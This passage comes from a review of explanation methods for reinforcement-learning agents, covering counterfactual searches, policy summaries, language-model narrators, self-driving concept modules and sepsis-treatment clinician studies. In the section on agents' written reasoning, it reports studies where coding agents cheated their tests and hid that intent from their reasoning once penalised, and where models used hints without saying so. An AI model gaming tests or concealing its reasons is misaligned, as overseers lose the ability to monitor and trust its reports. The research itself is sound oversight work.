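Gajcin and colleagues compared all four methods on their simulated network of five stations. Each state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day, and each station's bicycles, capacity and shortages. From 306 states the agent visited, they chose the 100 with the largest gaps between the best and worst action values.

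| | Generator | RACCER, original | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions explained | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training beforehand | about 16 hours | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | under 0.001 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed, out of 38 | about 26 | about 12 | about 22 | about 23 |

The 99 percent figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted any change of action as a success. An action consists of a source station, a destination and a number of bicycles, which gives 250 combinations, so a state in which the agent sent six bicycles instead of seven would count. The plausibility test is also easy to pass, since it checks only three capacity rules, such as that a station can't hold more bicycles than it has room for. The searches pass it automatically because they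 only visit states that the simulator can produce.

The number of changed features is the biggest problem for an operator. Someone who asks why the agent moved bicycles from station 2 to station 4 would be shown a second situation that differs from the real one in at least a dozen readings, and would have to guess which of them mattered. The differences are numerous partly because the second situation must be reachable, and many readings change together as time passes. An engineer could restore the readings to their real values one by one and run the policy each time, but some of the resulting combinations would be impossible.

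How much the waiting time matters depends on the job. Trane's cooling agent acted every five minutes. If its explanations took as long as these, the original RACCER would leave an operator less than two minutes to decide before the next action, and RACCER-Advance would leave more than four. Lyft's software matches drivers every few seconds, so none of the searches could explain a match before the next round, but a driver who contests a match weeks later can easily wait three minutes.

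The generator is fast enough for all of these uses. It produces each state in less than a millisecond, so software could generate one for every alternative action and discard those that break a rule or fail to change the decision. This filter would still miss impossible states that no written rule covers. The 16 hours of training produce a generator for only one policy, so an agent that keeps learning would repeatedly need a new one.

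These times come from a small simulation, and larger systems would probably take longer. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the explanations are useful.

### Replaying a failure with different actions

After an accident, people often want to know what the agent should have done. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a simulated car that hits another car on a motorway. The car would have been safe in either adjacent lane, but another vehicle was blocking the way to the left. A counterfactual that shows only the final state cannot show which of the two lanes the car could have reached.

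ACTER goes back a few steps from the crash and looks for other actions that would have avoided it. It favors sequences that make few, small changes to recent actions. It first replays the episode with the other cars behaving as they did, then with different traffic to see whether the new actions would still work.

The method found an alternative for 89 percent of 247 crashes, with an average of more than two different alternatives per crash. These alternatives also avoided a crash in about 85 percent of the replays with different traffic. In a second simulation, where an agent waters and harvests a tomato plant, the method found a way to save the plant in all 62 failures, but the reported score for other weather conditions was zero. Taken at face value, this means the alternatives would have worked only in the weather that had already occurred, so they correctly explained the loss but would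 not help with the next plant.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, address actions that vary smoothly, such as insulin doses. They look for a sequence of doses that earns more reward than the original while staying close to it. The distance between the two is

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ),

where aₜ is the original dose at time t, a′ₜ is the alternative, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the original dose makes the same absolute change count for more when the dose was small. To find the new doses, they train a second policy whose reward is reduced in proportion to D. They can also make it follow a doctor's rule, such as giving 0.03 units whenever blood sugar is below 100 mg/dL. In their example, the original doses earn a reward of 12.8 over one hour and the alternative earns 13.7.

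Both methods are more useful to a developer than to someone who wants to know why the agent acted as it did. A better set of doses shows that the agent could have done more for the patient, but not why it chose the doses it gave.

### What a live system may lack

All of these searches need a simulator that engineers can set to any state they choose, because a real building or patient can't be returned to an earlier state to try a different action. Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function for setting the state even to their own bicycle simulation.

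Some companies have part of what they would need. Royal Bank of Canada has its simulated market, but an engineer would also have to restore the network's memory to replay one of Aiden's decisions. Trane's 15-minute energy predictions are not enough to work out the state of the whole plant several steps later. The hospital records used to evaluate the AI Clinician contain only the treatments that patients actually received. ACTER suggests building an approximate simulator from such records but leaves this to future work. Any error in that simulator could then lead to an explanation that makes a confident but false claim about what would have happened.

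### The Court's version is simpler

The Court of Justice of the EU suggested telling people how far a change in their personal data "would have led to a different result". Most of the methods above explain something else. RACCER-Advance describes a possible future, while RACCER-Rewind and ACTER change the agent's earlier actions, which the affected person usually did not control. The generator comes closest because it changes the state directly, but it may alter two-thirds of the features, including some unrelated to the person.

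A simpler method fits the Court's suggestion better. A company could change each of the few items of data about the person in turn, keeping everything else fixed, and rerun the policy. This needs no simulator and takes a fraction of a second. The company could also find the point at which the result changes, which a single counterfactual does not show. An applicant who learns that they would have succeeded with twice the income still doesn't know whether another 5 percent would have been enough.

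The company would still choose which comparison to report. A driver might have received a better trip either by starting work an hour earlier or by having declined fewer trips in the past. A company that didn't want to discuss how it treats declined trips could truthfully mention only the first. The driver could repeat that explanation correctly without learning what to contest. Offering several counterfactuals would help, but each method in the bike-sharing test returned only one per decision.

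If nothing about the driver would have changed the result, the company should have to report that as well. That would be more honest than searching other people's data and the weather until it found an alternative.

### Showing the policy at chosen moments

A counterfactual explains one decision. To get a general idea of how an agent behaves, people can watch it, but most of what they see will be routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed choosing the moments automatically, much as sports scouts cut together clips of a player. Their program runs the agent in simulation and gives each state an importance of

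I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a),

the gap between its best and worst action values. If the policy always takes the best action, this is the same as the weight that VIPER uses. The program keeps the states with the largest gaps, along with what happened just before and after each one.

In the experiments, each summary had five 40-step clips from the game Pac-Man. Forty people compared agents with different amounts of training and tried to pick the better one. They succeeded more often with these summaries than with randomly chosen clips or the first clips from the agent's play. The opening clips were sometimes misleading, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on.

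The heat pump example shows a weakness in this measure. The gap is much smaller at 21 °C than at 19 or 23 °C, so a short summary would mostly show the pump heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone, as any thermostat would. An attentive viewer might notice the effect of price in the surrounding hours, but the summary wouldn't draw attention to it. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, rather than with the least important one. This can preserve a clip of a decision that is less critical but distinctive. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the variant helped participants distinguish the two weakest agents.

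The measure also relies on the agent's own action values, so it may miss important situations if the agent is badly trained. Gajcin and Dusparic found a sign of this when they tried to prevent the motorway crashes by changing a single action. Changing the action that HIGHLIGHTS ranked as most important prevented 23 percent of crashes, while changing the action the agent was least certain about prevented 53 percent. The pattern reversed with the tomato plant, where changing the HIGHLIGHTS choice worked in 92 percent of cases and changing the uncertain one worked in none. A supervisor who wants to know an agent's limits should therefore ask for moments chosen by more than one method.

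Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025), but it suits tasks that people can watch. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, summaries of this kind don't work well for agents such as personal assistants, whose inputs are not visual. The cooling plant's 50 measurements aren't visual either, so a video of them changing would explain little.

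In industry, examples may be more useful for comparing two policies. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes a study design in which people see an agent's old and updated policies side by side in a grid game. One group sees them in the situation where the two policies' scores differ most. A bank or building manager who has to approve an updated agent could use such a comparison to see what the update changes.

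### Teaching a policy with wrong examples

Demonstrations can also teach people what trade-offs an agent makes. Suppose a robot taxi loses one point per move and an unknown number of points for crossing mud. If it takes two extra moves to avoid a patch of mud, the mud penalty must be at least two points. If it drives through another patch when avoiding it would take four extra moves, the penalty is at most four. A well-chosen series of examples can narrow down the reward this way without showing anyone the formula.

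Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested whether mistakes would make such lessons more effective, as they sometimes do in mathematics classes. Participants learned the policies of two robots on small grids: the taxi, and a robot that could save energy by picking up a skateboard. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and received corrections after wrong answers, but the practice questions differed:

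- The first group predicted the robot's path.
- The second group predicted the path and explained their reasoning in writing.
- The third group saw a wrong path, explained the error, and then gave and explained the right path.

The wrong paths were based on mistakes people often made in an earlier study, such as driving through mud because they underestimated the penalty for it. Participants took one test straight after the lesson and a second 24 to 36 hours later.

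Of the 39 people who took part, 30 returned for the second test. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Neither new kind of question produced significantly better predictions, better retention or a greater sense of understanding. The groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the first group got slightly worse. Narayan presents this trend as a finding that the new questions improve retention, but the data don't support that, because differences this small could easily be due to chance. With 8 to 12 people per group at the second test, the study could also have missed a real benefit. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 and perhaps 40 per group.

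Of the 25 people who gave written answers, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and trade-offs. They generally predicted the robots better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. They may have been better at the task, but the pattern suggests that people who need to anticipate an agent should learn what it is rewarded for, and that telling them is sometimes the quickest way. For example, an operator of the bike-sharing agent could read in the reward formula how heavily a shortage counts, instead of watching many transfers to work it out.

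A viewer who infers the reward from examples must also assume that the robot acts optimally, as Narayan's robots did. A trained network may cross the mud because it never learned to avoid it, and the viewer would then wrongly conclude that mud carries only a small penalty.

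## Explanations in words

People need some practice to read a decision tree or a chart of Shapley values, and they can't ask either one follow-up questions. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with 26 medical and policy researchers, all but one of whom said that being unable to converse with explanations was a main frustration. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, seem to offer a solution, because they can turn almost any data into clear prose and then answer questions about it.

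Explanations in words can come from two sources. If an agent doesn't produce text, like a network that controls a cooling plant, engineers can add a *narrator*, a separate language model that describes what the agent does. Other agents, including those that write computer code, are language models and write out their reasoning before they act. A narrator can be wrong because it never had the relevant information, while an agent that writes its own reasoning had that information but may leave it out.

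### Describing a controller from outside

A language model that explains an agent's decisions uses the information engineers put in its prompt and what it learned in training about subjects such as heating and traffic. *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems* (2024) gave a language model the Shapley values for a simulated building controller to explain in writing to building operators, who could then ask it questions.

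For the heat pump at 21 °C and 10 cents, the narrator would receive a share of 1/3 for price and 1/6 for temperature. It could truthfully write that the price mattered most. It would probably add that the pump was storing heat while electricity was cheap, because a heat pump that works well would do that. But the faulty pump from the section on attribution, which heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones alone, has the same two shares in this state, so the narrator would explain its decision the same way.

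### Questioning a simulator before answering

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give the narrator a way to test its guesses. Their method, AXIS, explains the behaviour of simulated cars:

1. A user asks about an action, such as why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane.
2. Software turns the recorded positions, speeds and manoeuvres into text for the language model.
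3. The language model sends a query to a driving simulator. It can remove a vehicle, add one, force one to make a different manoeuvre, or request what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.
4. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the result, including each component of the reward.
5. The language model drafts an explanation, then sends another query or stops. After ten rounds at most, it writes a final answer from everything it has collected.

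In the lane-change example, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when one language model prevented vehicle 1 from cutting in. Removing vehicle 1 altogether also made the lane change unnecessary. The explanation that vehicle 0 moved to avoid vehicle 1 is therefore based on an experiment as well as a plausible reading of the scene.

The same approach could show why the heat pump runs in a room that is warm enough. If the narrator had the simulator leave the pump off, the room would cool to 19 °C and the pump would have to run an hour later. The narrator would need to average many runs, because the next hour's price varies. At a price of 10 cents, waiting would cost 9 cents after discounting, so that run alone would suggest that heating now wasted a cent. At 30 cents, waiting would cost 27. The average cost of waiting is 18 cents, which justifies heating now.

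Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model judged each explanation by comparing it with an expert's and then using it to pick a car's goal and next action from four options.

| Language model | Correctness out of 5, alone → with AXIS | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
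| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, and the judge predicted goals better for four of the five. But it predicted the next action worse for three. Two of those three scores, 45 and 50 percent, are below the 53 percent the judge got with no explanation. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so these drops amount to one to three answers and may be due to chance, as may some of the gains.

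The scores also overstate how well the method would work in practice. For each question, the researchers reported the draft with the best combination of correctness and subjective appeal, and they measured correctness against the expert's explanation. A real user would have no such explanation to compare drafts with and would receive the last one. Later drafts were not always better. Llama sometimes removed a vehicle it had not yet tested and then based its whole explanation on that last result.

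No people took part in the evaluation, and the cars appear to have run planning algorithms that search ahead rather than policies learned from reward. AXIS should also work with a learned policy, since it needs only a simulator in which engineers can override the agent's actions. Many live systems don't have such a simulator, which is also a problem for the counterfactual searches.

### How often narrators are wrong

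Language models that explain agents' decisions have rarely been used on working equipment. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four studies reached a pilot, and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers classed 63 as research only, but they think language models that advise operators alongside a conventional controller deserve trials.

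*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) reports the most careful test of explanations in words for industrial controllers. The controllers run a greenhouse, a building and a chemical process, and they use predictive control instead of reinforcement learning. Suppose the controller starts cooling a greenhouse at 22 °C because sunshine would otherwise heat it to 28 °C, above its limit of 25 °C. The software removes the cooling from the plan and recalculates the temperature to see whether it would exceed the limit. A language model puts the finding into words only after this check.

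The explanations scored 0.48 for the greenhouse, 0.39 for the building and 0.41 for the chemical process. The score measures how similar the explanations are, in meaning and fact, to reasons that people had written down, with 1 meaning full agreement. A score of 0.48 therefore does not mean that 52 percent of the explanations were false. After two to three days of adjustment to a particular application, the score rose to about 0.88. Experts rated the accuracy of the explanations at only 3.29 out of 5.

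Naagarajan and colleagues also replaced the language model with other models and with fixed templates. The ranking of causes in the explanations stayed much the same, so their correctness came from the evidence, and the language model made them easier to read. But the evidence came from the controller's explicit goals and limits, which a network trained on reward doesn't have in that form.

An explanation written without such evidence can be very wrong. In *Grid-Mind* (2026), a language model helps engineers assess new connections to a power grid. When asked how much load one point on a test network could take, the model answered about 127 megawatts without running the calculation. The verified limit was 3.9 megawatts. The developers now send such questions directly to the calculating software and scan every answer for numbers that no calculation supports. The same checks would suit descriptions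 of a learning agent, although the model was not describing one here.

In traffic control, researchers have sometimes treated the existence of an explanation as enough to make a system transparent, even though the explanation may be false. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) pairs the controller that proposes signal phases with a language model that diagnoses congestion, flags risks and explains decisions. The paper calls this system more transparent than black-box reinforcement learning because it produces explanations as well as actions.

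For actual error counts, the best source is a toy world. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, which bases its text on a copied decision tree, used agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The researchers had written these agents by hand and therefore knew the true reasons. An expert marked 20 explanations for each condition. For agents that explored first and were pursuing a long-term goal, the results were:

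| What the narrator received | Strategy correct | Specific goal correct |
|---|---|---|
| The path through the tree | 90% | 25% |
| Raw records of states and actions | 40% | 5% |

The path helped a lot, but the narrator still got the specific goal wrong three times out of four. For agents that put rescue first, raw records did about as well as the path. Lay readers struggled to spot invented facts, and in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) these did not affect which explanations participants found helpful.

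Language models that explain an agent's behavior may just be repeating what they learned in training about a familiar task. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, using 91 failures by agents in two simple games. When they hid the identity of the spacecraft-landing game and rearranged its data, the explanations stayed about as good or improved slightly. Adding the game's documentation to the prompt made the explanations worse. These results are encouraging, although GPT-5 was both one of the tested models and the judge. However, a recording of a crash shows only how the craft came down, not why the network fired an engine.

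*Translate Policy to Language* (2025) tries to get closer to the agent's reasons by training the narrator to infer the agent's decision, which the prompt omits so that the narrator can't restate it. If this succeeds, the narrator gives a reason that predicts the action, but it may not be the agent's reason, because several reasons can predict the same action.

Engineers also have to decide when an agent's actions should be explained. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether a taxi controlled by reinforcement learning should explain its action to the passenger. The model is instructed to give an explanation only if the action clearly conflicts with what the passenger requested, and does so "for a clear safety reason". A model that followed these instructions would not explain braking caused by a fault, because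 there would be no safety reason for it.

### A test car whose labels are part of the decision

In September 2026, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and Motional, a self-driving taxi developer, published *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* in *Nature*. The paper presents CW-Net, a module that engineers insert into the network that plans the car's path, making the explanation part of the decision.

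According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the module translates the planner's internal signals into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose what to do. This is the concept-bottleneck design described earlier, running on a real car. The researchers trained the module on 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts. Its explanations use these fixed labels rather than sentences written by a language model.

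Motional does not appear to have trained the planner by reinforcement learning. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), written by a Motional employee, describes networks trained on large amounts of driving data and mentions no reward. The test used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. On benchmarks, CW-Net's driving performance was within 1 percent of leading algorithms'.

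During the tests, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. A system that generated verbal explanations from only the scene and the braking would probably also have given the cone as the reason.

The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the concepts showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. A separate emergency system braked the car. MIT News and Tomov differ on whether the car had detected the cyclist properly, but both report that the planner would not have stopped by itself. CW-Net could not explain the emergency braking, which happened outside the planner. Similarly, an explanation of Google's or Trane's cooling agents would not cover a safety constraint that blocked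 an action, so an operator would need to know which part of the system had acted.

Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the car acts only on the concepts. The concept scores do determine the path, but a score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" could still carry other information, which is the leakage problem again.

### When the agent writes its own reasoning

Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning to work as agents, and coding agents are in everyday commercial use. For a coding agent, the state is the task plus the files and messages it has seen so far. Its actions include editing files and running commands, and the reward may depend on whether the finished program passes its tests. Before acting, the agent usually writes out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*.

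Researchers have begun to use such agents for physical control, so far mostly in simulation. *OracleTSC* (2026) trains a language model by reinforcement learning to choose traffic signal phases at road junctions. The model performs about as well as specialised opaque controllers, and the paper presents the model's written rationale as making it more transparent.

The reasoning a language model writes before it acts has some influence on the action, because the model produces each word from all the earlier ones. But the network also does much calculation that never appears as text. If the reward depends only on the result, training favours reasoning that leads to good results, even if that reasoning does not reflect what drove the decision and so does not explain it.

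Suppose a language model controlled the heat pump. At 21 °C and a price of 10 cents, it correctly writes that the room has cooled in the last hour, and it turns the pump on. When an engineer raises the price to 30 cents and changes nothing else, the model keeps the pump off. Its decision therefore depended on the price, which it didn't mention in its written reasoning.

*ProcessLight* (2026) ties each step of a traffic agent's reasoning to traffic evidence that software can verify. This would catch a false statement about a queue, but not the omission in the heat pump example, where every statement was correct.

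### Measurements of whether the reasoning is true

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran essentially the heat pump test on multiple-choice questions. They asked models each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

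They also trained models by reinforcement learning on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most test settings they mentioned it in under 2 percent of cases. The models date from early 2025, so the exact rates no longer describe current models.

Training can also make an agent's account of its decisions less true. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a coding agent whenever its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat its tests instead of solving the problem. The agent learned to keep these intentions out of its reasoning but still often cheated. Anyone who judged it by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting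 strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

A model's written account of its reasoning can be incomplete even if no one has trained it to conceal anything. A model that needs to write out its steps leaves a record of them, but it may leave no record if it can do the same work internally.

Another kind of test changes the words of an explanation and checks whether the action changes too. *GridDriver* (2026) describes a language model that produces a driving path together with an explanation. Changing the words changed the planned path, so they had some influence on it. The tests also showed that the model had trouble connecting the words to the car's sensor data and keeping its reasoning consistent. The researchers ran the model on a research vehicle but did not let it steer.

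Sometimes a model's explanation contradicts its action. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five general language models control the heater and fan of a simulated box by following instructions, with no training by reward on this task. The smaller models often misunderstood what the heater or fan would do, and some explained the situation correctly but then acted against their own explanation. An operator can spot such a contradiction, but has no similar sign when an explanation leaves something out. The two most capable models gave explanations that fitted the physics, though Østensen and colleagues warn that even coherent reasoning may not be faithful to the process that produced the action.

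### Why incomplete reasoning still helps

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. *Self-CTRL* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps an outsider predict what the model will do with related inputs. In its example, a model truthfully explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but anyone who knows it can predict where the model will go wrong.

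By this standard, models' explanations of their own behaviour contain information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave such explanations to other models and found that, on average, they improved predictions of what the first model would do. But in about 7 percent of cases for the most advanced models and 15 percent for small ones, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. For some combinations of model and task, the explanations gave no benefit. Rachum and colleagues report that none of the explanation methods tested on an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS, helped a predictor more than having no explanation.

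Evidence from coding agents is more direct. Baker and colleagues also had a language model look for cheating by an agent trained without the penalty. The language model caught 95 percent of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 60 percent when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Written reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If an agent writes down a plan to cheat, the developer can check the code to confirm it. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, as the penalised agent showed. A developer who reads thousands of records can accept some omissions, but a person who wants to contest one decision needs the explanation of that decision to be correct.

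### Fluency and the six requirements

Fluent explanations can appear to meet all six requirements, because a language model answers confidently whenever people ask for an agent's reasons, its limits or advice on overriding it. Whether the explanations actually meet those requirements depends on the evidence behind them.

| Requirement | Narrator | Agent's own written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | Only as far as its evidence goes | Partly; it may omit the deciding factor |
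| What change would alter it | Yes, if software tests the change on the agent | A suggestion, which engineers must test |
| General behaviour known before use | No, though it can summarise tests | No, though many records can show patterns |
| Known limits | Only those that tests have found | Some, when the text reveals a fault |
| A checkable record | No, the evidence must be stored separately | Partly, as a record of what the agent wrote |
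| Understanding enough to override | Partly, if it reports simulated results | Weakly, as a prompt to look closer |

Prose explanations are most useful where the law requires plain language, as the Platform Work Directive does for drivers. A narrator can put a short program into prose, and it could also turn the logged inputs and a tested counterfactual into a readable letter in the driver's language. The company would have to keep the log and the test result with the letter, because the letter alone would not show that it described the procedure "actually applied".

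The expected result of an action is the most useful thing a narrator connected to a simulator could add for an operator. Attributions, trees and most programs leave it out. AXIS averaged about five rounds of queries before it stopped, so the simulations would have to be fast to give an answer in time on a system like Trane's, which acts every five minutes.

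## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can be true and easy to read without helping anyone do their job. A building manager might understand it fully and still let the agent take a bad action. Researchers can only find out whether explanations help by testing them on people who have a decision to make, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

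### Four ways to judge an explanation

Rachum and colleagues describe three established ways to judge explanations of agents and propose repair as a fourth. Each is based on a different assumption about what it means to understand an agent.

| Measure | What counts as understanding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of trust or usefulness | People feel that they understand | Whether they do |
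| Fidelity | A simpler model gives the same outputs as the agent | Whether anyone can use the simpler model |
| Prediction | People can tell what the agent will do next | Whether the action is a good one |
| Repair | People can fix the agent when it is broken | Whether the explanation helps people who can't change the agent |

A household that memorised the heat pump's table could predict every action without knowing whether any of them saved money. A surrogate tree with thousands of leaves could match an agent perfectly but be too large to help anyone. An engineer can sometimes fix an agent by retraining it from scratch, without learning what was wrong, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the engineer understood the fault.

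Studies in hospitals have mostly measured what doctors prescribe after seeing a system's advice, which is closer to an operator's job. Some show only that the advice changed a decision, while others also try to establish whether it improved the decision.

### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, and guidelines leave much of the dosing to the doctor's judgement.

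The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, suggests doses of both. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, explain how it works:

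1. Software divides each patient's stay into four-hour periods and collects the vital signs, laboratory results and treatments for each one.
2. A clustering program sorts these periods into 750 groups with similar readings. Each group is a state.
3. The possible treatments form 25 actions, made up of five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor.
4. An algorithm called policy iteration estimates the value of each action in each state, with survival as the main goal, and the policy picks the action with the highest value.

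The policy is therefore a table with 750 rows, short enough to print. It is still hard to understand because each row applies to a group of patients that a computer formed from many readings at once. A doctor cannot interpret "group 412" the way a household can interpret "21 °C and 10 cents".

It is also hard to know whether the policy is any good, because past patients received whatever their doctors chose. Researchers usually estimate its value by *weighted importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. For each period, they calculate

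probability that the policy would choose the treatment given ÷ probability that doctors would choose it

and multiply the results together. If doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time, each matching period roughly doubles a patient's weight, so ten in a row make the patient count about a thousand times as much. A single mismatch can reduce the weight almost to zero. The estimate can therefore depend on a small number of patients. Sivaraman and colleagues note that bias in this kind of evaluation may be one reason why the AI Clinician's advice often departs from what doctors think best.

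The AI Clinician's developers have since tested it on more recent patients. Imperial College London's clinical trial registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a study in which off-duty doctors reviewed the system's advice on batches of patient data. The next planned step was a bedside pilot with 64 participants in four intensive-care units, which had not begun enrolling when Imperial last updated the entry in February 2023. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that no hospital has adopted a system of this kind to recommend sepsis treatment.

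### Explanations that doctors liked but did not follow

In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat four patients from those records while thinking aloud. They chose moments when the system's advice differed from what most doctors had done. Each participant saw one patient with no advice, one with a plain recommendation, one with a chart of the five most important readings, and one with a ranked list of alternative treatments.

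The clinicians rated the system 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart than when they saw only the recommendation, and they said it increased their confidence more. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42 percent of the time with every format, compared with 33 percent when they saw no advice. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, so some of the difference in ratings may come from getting used to the system.

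The chart may have failed partly because it used Shapley values to show why a patient belonged to a particular group, but not why the system recommended a certain treatment for that group. One clinician asked why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors. The chart did not explain this, and the clinician rejected the advice.

Twelve of the 24 clinicians followed parts of a recommendation, for example by giving the fluids but holding back the vasopressor for an hour or two. Seven ignored the advice, three either followed it fully or not at all, and two accepted some of it every time. Clinicians also disliked the system's dose levels. One level was 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

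Eleven participants said they would want to examine the patient again, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The AI Clinician has no access to these tests. A note about this might have been more useful to the participants than the chart, because it would have shown them when their own information was better than the system's.

Nagendran and colleagues measured the effect of explanations on doses with a larger group. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each, drawn from a set of 24 patients, and asked them to enter a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each:

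| What the doctor saw besides the case | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | – | – |
| Doses that other doctors had prescribed | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| The AI Clinician's suggestion | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| The suggestion with a list of important inputs | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

The changes are relative to what doctors prescribed for the same patients with no extra information. They were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI Clinician's advice, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Adding the explanation made almost no difference, and doctors took about as long per case with it (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds).

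The doctors later rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. Several doctors said that the listed inputs made no physiological sense as reasons for the dose. Doctors would react the same way whether the agent had made a mistake or found a pattern they didn't know about, and they cannot tell which from a list of inputs.

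These results don't prove that the explanations were useless. A good explanation should make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. The experiment could not separate them because nobody knew the right doses. The table also combines changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether doctors prescribed better.

### Rejecting unsafe advice

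Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London then tested whether doctors would catch clearly dangerous advice, in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They set up a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each of 38 doctors treated six patients. The doctors prescribed doses, saw a recommendation on a screen and could revise their doses. They then said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give its own doses automatically.

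The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe. The other two were extreme, such as sharply raising the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The screen always showed four explanations at once:

- how much higher the recommended action's value was than the alternatives'
- how the doses would change the patient's predicted risk of dying soon
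- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had influenced the system most

The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's more prominent figure of 92 percent also includes cases where doctors did not stop the unsafe advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Counting these cases is reasonable, since the colleague would probably have rejected the advice, but it assumes one is available. Without one, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

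In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors who had meant to override the advice gave in. So an operator who can recognise a bad action may still fail to override it, for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

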